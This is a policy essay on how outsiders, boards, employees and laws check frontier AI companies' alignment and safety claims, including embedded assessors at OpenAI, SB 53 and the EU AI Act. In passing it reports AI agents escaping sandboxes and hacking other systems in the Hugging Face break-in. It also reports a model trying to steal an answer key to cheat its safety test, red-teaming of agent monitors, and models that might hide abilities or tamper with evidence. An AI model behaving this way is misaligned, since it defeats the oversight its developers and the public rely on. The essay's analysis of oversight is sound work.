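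In a trial run in 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They published their report with two reviews, one by other colleagues and one by METR. According to Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), METR could read all the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, and Anthropic edited the report in response to the reviews. Outside reviewers have since published assessments of two parts of the August 2026 report, on misalignment and on automated research. The misalignment assessment appeared more than two months after the report.

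The terms of a review matter more than the reviewer's name, as two METR reviews illustrate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, which helps readers judge how much to trust a redacted document. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this in a note at the top, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed material, though not whether it did.

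### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that AI companies should let external assessors work inside them. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release. That is too late if the worst dangers arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Such a test may also reveal little if the model recognises that it is being tested, and it can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

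Sam Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would host evaluators with employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase.

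| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
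| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

METR had already taken part in a shorter exercise. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work in July and August that exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

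#### Scope and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their full chains of thought. It can also examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In its report, Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions.

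If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee. All of these people are part of OpenAI, so Transluce's best protection is its right to publish the list of refusals. OpenAI may be less inclined to refuse if it has to explain its refusals in public.

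#### Conflicts of interest

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check who enters its offices, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh critic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses.

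Goodfire is the least independent of the four, because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but its presence doesn't count as an independent check on the company's claims.

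#### Publication

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise controls the text, and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Under similar terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

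Two restrictions are more serious. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks first appear in such models. The public will therefore read only about released models, and only the Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings.

The other restriction is that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But a researcher's remark that a monitor often fails might be very useful to an assessor, and if Apollo Research couldn't establish it independently, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research could then say only that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions.

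#### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so the agreement doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's work, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding.

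OpenAI can answer that this is only a first phase. It has to protect its models from theft, and few people have experience of giving outsiders this much access to an AI company. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but worries that it is quietly retreating from the stronger pledge. The terms of the 2027 assessment will be good evidence of whether it is.

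GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal, offers a standard for judging those terms. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising disputes. The assessments should cover how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's pilot touches on much of this, but only for weeks or months at a time, so a company could change its practices the day after the assessors left. Anthropic's own proposal on the subject, due on 15 December, will show whether the company asks governments to require assessments that meet this standard.

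### Boards and trusts

OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, but ignoring the group's advice leaves a record. That record gives the advice some force only if somebody above the leadership reads it.

OpenAI's board is supposed to check the company's safety claims from inside. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* had earlier reported that the board could hold back a model even if the company's leaders thought it safe. On paper, this is the strongest power any checker at OpenAI has.

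Directors may find it difficult to use their power to block a release. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but the board's reversal over Altman in 2023 showed directors that staff and investors can overturn a decision the board has the formal power to make. Directors also depend on executives for most of what they know about the models. The unredacted report from Transluce will give them a second source, which may be the most useful result of the pilot.

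Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more ways to influence decisions before a crisis, because it receives the Risk Reports and can call in outside reviewers. But it can block a decision only when the company's case relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models, because the policy requires the Trust's approval only then. It learns of all other decisions afterwards.

The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role" in a decision. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could emphasise other reasons. The Trust could respond by requesting an external review of the report's reasoning, so its two powers are more useful together.

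### Employees

Employees are there every day and see more than any outsider. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of its employees. Everyone with regular clearance used to get the complete report, but most staff now receive a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

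Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one option is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which matters because the officer interprets the policy and approves decisions under it. If the complaint is about the officer, the options must include a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and to update the board each quarter, including on complaints it finds baseless. It must promptly notify the board of a confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk, but notifying the public is optional. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy that lets employees ask informally whether something would count as a breach. This should help employees who are unsure, because they can ask without making a formal accusation.

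OpenAI has comparable channels. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety as well as ordinary misconduct, and forbids retaliation. Employees have had an anonymous hotline since 2024. OpenAI also recognises their right to go to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, and the law separately protects some whistleblowers. But OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. In AI safety the two can overlap, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may be details of how the company trained it.

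A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard that line can be to draw. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

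The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to work with an outside evaluator can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge them, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. An independent investigator could examine all of this without publishing secrets.

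Whoever is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about contact with an evaluator may say less to the next evaluator. The following month, OpenAI invited four assessors, who will rely on frank conversations with its staff. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what employees may tell assessors, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits or makes an honest mistake about them.

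### Compliance reviews and graded audits

Each year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has complied with its own procedures. The reviewer can establish whether a Risk Report came out on time, whether the right people approved it, and whether the company investigated its employees' complaints. The reviewer should also catch lapses like the late tests that Anthropic reported in 2024.

Compliance reviews are fairly cheap, and two competent reviewers should usually agree. But Anthropic limits its review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". If the company followed every step and still wrongly concluded that a model was aligned, it would pass. A company would also pass more easily with a vague policy than with a demanding one. Anthropic promises to commission the review but not to publish the result.

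A broader audit would also ask whether the company's conclusions are right. The difficulty for readers is that "audited" could then mean anything from a week with the company's documents to a year with its models. Auditors can deal with this by grading each audit according to how much they were able to verify. An invented scale might have four grades:

1. The auditor read the company's documents and interviewed its staff.
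2. The auditor also saw confidential evidence, such as test results and redacted passages.
3. The auditor ran tests of its own on internal models and records.
4. The auditor had continuous access, and checked that neither staff nor AI systems had altered the records.

METR's review of the 2025 pilot report would earn at least a 2. The assessments at OpenAI should earn a 3 if the access proves adequate, though only for the parts of the company they cover. The continuous assessments that GovAI recommends would come closest to a 4. The highest grade matters more as models do more of the research, because a misaligned model might tamper with the evidence an auditor relies on.

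A depth grade measures how thorough an audit was, not how safe the company's models are. A thorough audit could find that the models are badly misaligned, and a shallow one could find nothing wrong. An auditor should therefore publish the grade next to the findings, so that a company can't advertise the grade and leave out the findings.

Companies would do best to use both compliance reviews and deep audits. Compliance reviews suit precisely worded promises, such as Anthropic's deadlines for its reports. Claim 1 in Anthropic's Risk Report needs a deep audit, since no procedure can guarantee that a model isn't hiding something. Auditors also need to be willing to refuse to give an assessment. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which was more informative than a weak endorsement.

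| Checker | What they can see | Independence | What they may publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewers at Anthropic | Nearly all of a Risk Report | No financial interest, and the Trust approves them | Anything that isn't confidential | None |
| Yearly compliance reviewer at Anthropic | Whether the company followed its procedures | Anthropic commissions the review | No promise of publication | None |
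| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | The models, tests and records that OpenAI agrees to share | Varies, with Goodfire closest to the company | Reports that OpenAI may redact; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | None, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Helps choose Anthropic's directors | Can request a public review | Can withhold approval if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
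| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal evidence | Part of the company | No public role | None, because leadership can overrule it |
| OpenAI's board | What executives report, and Transluce's full findings | Formally oversees the executives | No stated duty to publish | Can hold back a release |
| Employees | The most, depending on their clearance | The company pays them and can dismiss them | Little, because of confidentiality rules | None, but they can report breaches or resign |

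## What the law can enforce

Unlike the people who check a company's claims from inside, governments and courts can fine the company or order it to keep a promise, if a law covers that promise. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which include misalignment only where it could lead to a disaster. None of them requires an alignment plan as such. Older consumer protection, charity and securities laws can apply to other public statements, and several attorneys general have already sued OpenAI over its claims about safety.

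### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law.

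A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A misaligned model could do either of the last two. The framework must also cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

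SB 53 therefore covers only part of an alignment plan. Rules for monitoring AI agents that could cause a catastrophe belong in the framework. The framework doesn't have to include a research strategy, a behaviour specification or a pledge of computing power, and if a company leaves one of these out, SB 53 doesn't require the company to carry it out. If OpenAI had made its Superalignment pledge in 2026, it could have left the promised 20% of computing power out of its framework.

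The law lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. But it sets no minimum standard and only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. The company even describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, describes a dispute over Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google updated Deep Think in February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the group that the mode ran on the older model, whose safety tests still applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week later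 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model. Even if it had, Google's own criteria would partly determine whether the company owed the public a report a week earlier.

#### Changes, false statements and whistleblowers

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need permission, even to weaken the framework. The wording seems to let a company loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and disclose the change up to 30 days later. The attorney general could argue, though, that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the law requires.

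SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, about catastrophic risk, and about how the company manages that risk. The ban on misleading statements about risk isn't limited to the framework, so it could cover a blog post, a roadmap or an interview. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind has probably not made a false statement, so the ban is more useful against claims about the present, such as "our monitors cover every agent", than against promises about the future.

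Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents get special protection. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who complained. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

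Outside evaluators are not on the list of people an employee may tell, so the protection would not clearly cover a researcher dismissed over what he told METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for that reason. The protection would cover a researcher who took the same concern to the attorney general and had reasonable cause to believe it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and is at most $1 million for each one. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to block a release.

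### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state finalised amendments the following spring, according to the sources listed in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws share California's definitions of a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, its 30-day rule on changes and its ban on false statements, so all three apply to the same part of an alignment plan.

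| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and an outside auditor checks each year |
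| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The words "in detail" may prove to be New York's most useful addition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask companies for more information without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will have to file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement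 covers owners and contact details, not safety.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring an audit. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

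The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This duty is stronger than Anthropic's voluntary promise of a yearly compliance review, which doesn't include a commitment to publish the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's framework, and doesn't have to test any models.

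Illinois's whistleblower section largely follows California's and adds the state's emergency management agency to the authorities employees can report to. Latham & Watkins (2026) confirm that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the company's revenue. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

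The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show it another way. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

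This chapter comes closer to requiring an alignment plan than any of the state laws. Every signatory must assess the risk of people losing control of a model and consider the model's tendencies, including misalignment with what people intend. It must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk is within that limit. This is in substance a commitment to pause, so Anthropic accepted under the Code a duty much like the one it removed from its own policy in February 2026. Each signatory still sets its own limit, and a lax limit would rarely require it to pause.

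The public sees less of this than regulators do. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their full framework, and any updates within five business days of confirming them. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral, which had no published framework in July 2026, may therefore have given the AI Office an unpublished one. California also keeps the regular summaries of risk from internal use confidential. GovAI observes that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear to contain broadly the same information as those summaries and the reports due under the Code, so Anthropic voluntarily publishes information that the law requires it to give only to officials.

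The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to a report in The Next Web that month, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

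The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The reported plan is not an accusation or a finding against either company.

The companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers hold this view. The argument is stronger for a model that was never released than for one already on sale in Europe. If it succeeds, the Act will be weakest before release, when OpenAI and Anthropic have had some of their worst incidents.

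### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect about six weeks earlier. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating required safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI released the model without them. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

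OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model with high cyber ability could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It didn't argue that it had put the safeguards in place. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

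This answer has two weaknesses. OpenAI conceded it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also explained the wording only when it released the model, although it could have amended the framework first. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, but she writes for the group that made the complaint, so her account isn't neutral.

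Ambiguity in a company's framework might be a poor defence under SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements, but not a company's failure to follow its framework. An honest misreading could therefore still count as a breach, and would probably affect the penalty more than the finding of a breach. But a judge might hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings. A regulator who could settle the meaning before a release would avoid the problem, but SB 53 doesn't provide for one.

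The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, OpenAI had denied the allegation and the state had made no known finding. The complaint still made OpenAI explain publicly how it interprets its own rule.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, but SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies need to report only "critical safety incidents". Most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt.

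The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test, but it may not, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to escape. A prosecutor could argue that the test was not designed to produce the relevant behaviour, but would still have to prove that the models deceived OpenAI and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

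California's governor vetoed an earlier, tougher bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, and signed SB 53 after industry objections had softened it. Wiener told KQED that the law is still strong and that his work on AI isn't finished.

State officials turned to other laws. In August, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, describing the model as trying to steal an answer key so that it could cheat in its own safety test (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Later that month, Alabama began to investigate whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had broken consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California, which had its own formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,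 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state blames the break-in on this lack of safeguards. The attorney general's summary mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the suit shouldn't be counted as a result of the Midas Project's complaint.

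Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety and that it is a public nuisance. The difference matters for alignment plans because the state has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did to show deception, but a company can create a public nuisance without having promised anything. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public safety.

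### Consumer, charity and securities law

Consumer protection law is the broadest of the older routes. It generally forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to them, whether in an advertisement, a blog post or a safety policy. A company that describes safeguards it doesn't have may therefore be deceiving its customers. Vague self-praise, such as "we take safety seriously", is much harder to challenge than a factual claim because it is hard to prove false. The law also doesn't require a company to publish a plan or to follow one.

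Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). It names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Florida's attorney general said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026).

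Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, far more than SB 53 allows for breaking a framework once. Courts may count violations differently, but the possibility of such a large penalty gives companies a reason to take this kind of law seriously.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits mainly concern harm to chatbot users, including through dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They could still affect alignment plans, because the courts will have to decide which statements about safety are specific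 enough to be deceptive.

| Matter | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53 | Alleged and denied, with no known finding |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Filed in June, not decided |
| Alabama's investigation of OpenAI | Announced in August |
| Eight states' suit over ChatGPT's safety | Filed in October, not decided |
| California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in | Filed in November, not decided |
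| European Commission's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported as planned |

#### OpenAI's charitable mission

Attorneys general also have power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and they supervise how charities use their assets. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a non-profit foundation in control of the business. LAist reported that the foundation would hold about 26% of OpenAI, worth some $130 billion, and could appoint directors and step in on safety through a special committee. Critics doubted that the foundation would control the business in practice.

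California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. According to AI CERTs, the safety committee can halt the release of a model that breaches risk thresholds, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice of changes to its mission or control, and the state can hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, calls the agreement binding.

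This route may reach deeper into an alignment plan than SB 53 does, because the agreement covers who can stop a model. But it only requires OpenAI to have a committee with that power and doesn't require the committee to use it. The public can't enforce the agreement, and this route doesn't help with Anthropic, Google or Meta, because they don't have OpenAI's charitable origins.

#### Companies that sell shares

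A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything important to the value of its business. Regulators can act if it does, and so can shareholders who lose money. By contrast, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the three state AI laws. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June, according to Forkast.

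American securities law protects goals and forecasts more than statements of fact, particularly if the company warns investors about what could go wrong. If a company's share sale documents say that monitors cover all its internal agents when they cover only 80%, investors can challenge that as a false statement of fact. The main statutory protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a company's first public share sale, so a company about to list has a strong reason to check what it says about safety.

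Investors' interests differ from the public's, however. Shareholders can usually recover money only if a misleading statement caused them a loss. If a company quietly dropped a safeguard and its shares went up, they would have little to sue over, even if everyone else was in more danger. Securities law required Anthropic to be accurate when it stated in a filing that it had met its automated research threshold, but it didn't require any particular response to meeting the threshold.

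### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

If the law punishes a company for breaking its published framework, the easiest way to comply is to publish a framework that is hard to break. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for this objection. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary. The law makes Anthropic follow the framework, but the framework is vague. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

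SB 53 covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the current Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds, so Anthropic needed to write something more. That could explain why it has two documents, but not why the legal one has weaker safeguards. Anthropic could have put its existing promises on biological weapons and monitoring into the legal document and added the missing risks.

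The separation may not work. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description well, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic must follow both. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and lets the company choose it. Even if Anthropic is right, the ban on misleading statements still applies to Anthropic's statements about catastrophic risk in the voluntary policy.

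The evidence supports only part of the objection. Enforcement seems to have made Anthropic's binding document thinner, but it didn't make the company withdraw its voluntary one. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. Fear of the law is a poor explanation, because the promise was already absent from the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, and the company gave other reasons for dropping it. When OpenAI publishes its revised Preparedness Framework, readers can test the objection again by checking whether the company has made the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards clearer or weaker.

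Promises without legal force also fail. According to Gallagher, xAI set a 50% limit for dishonest answers on the MASK test in August 2025, and a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, the attorney general could now ask a court whether the company's framework contained such an exception. A specific promise is worth more if someone can challenge an apparent breach in court, even if that risk makes some companies more cautious about making one.

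#### Minimum content

Lawmakers can answer the objection by deciding what every framework must contain, so that a company can't gain by leaving things out. Gallagher argues for this and points out that audits alone won't help, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework. She compares AI with financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies being audited, writes the standards that auditors apply.

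She reports that Dean Ball thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. As with voluntary plans, that is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a law could still require a company to state who decides, what would make it stop and which exceptions it allows.

A law could also require companies to give 30 days' notice before they loosen a rule, instead of allowing them 30 days to explain the change afterwards. They could then no longer weaken a framework on the day of a release without outsiders knowing.

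Requiring minimum content risks every company doing only the minimum. The EU's Code is more demanding than SB 53, but it still lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators who set that limit themselves would need enough technical knowledge to defend it, and much of that knowledge is now inside the companies. California's attorney general said in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

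Laws about conduct avoid part of the problem. If California wins on public nuisance, OpenAI will be liable for what its models did, whatever it had promised. Publishing a vaguer plan would not protect a company from such a claim, and a careful plan that it had followed might help its defence. But these cases usually come after the harm, which is too late for the catastrophes the plans are meant to prevent.

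Congress could change these rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three main federal bills pending in early December would create a regulator able to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but none had passed.
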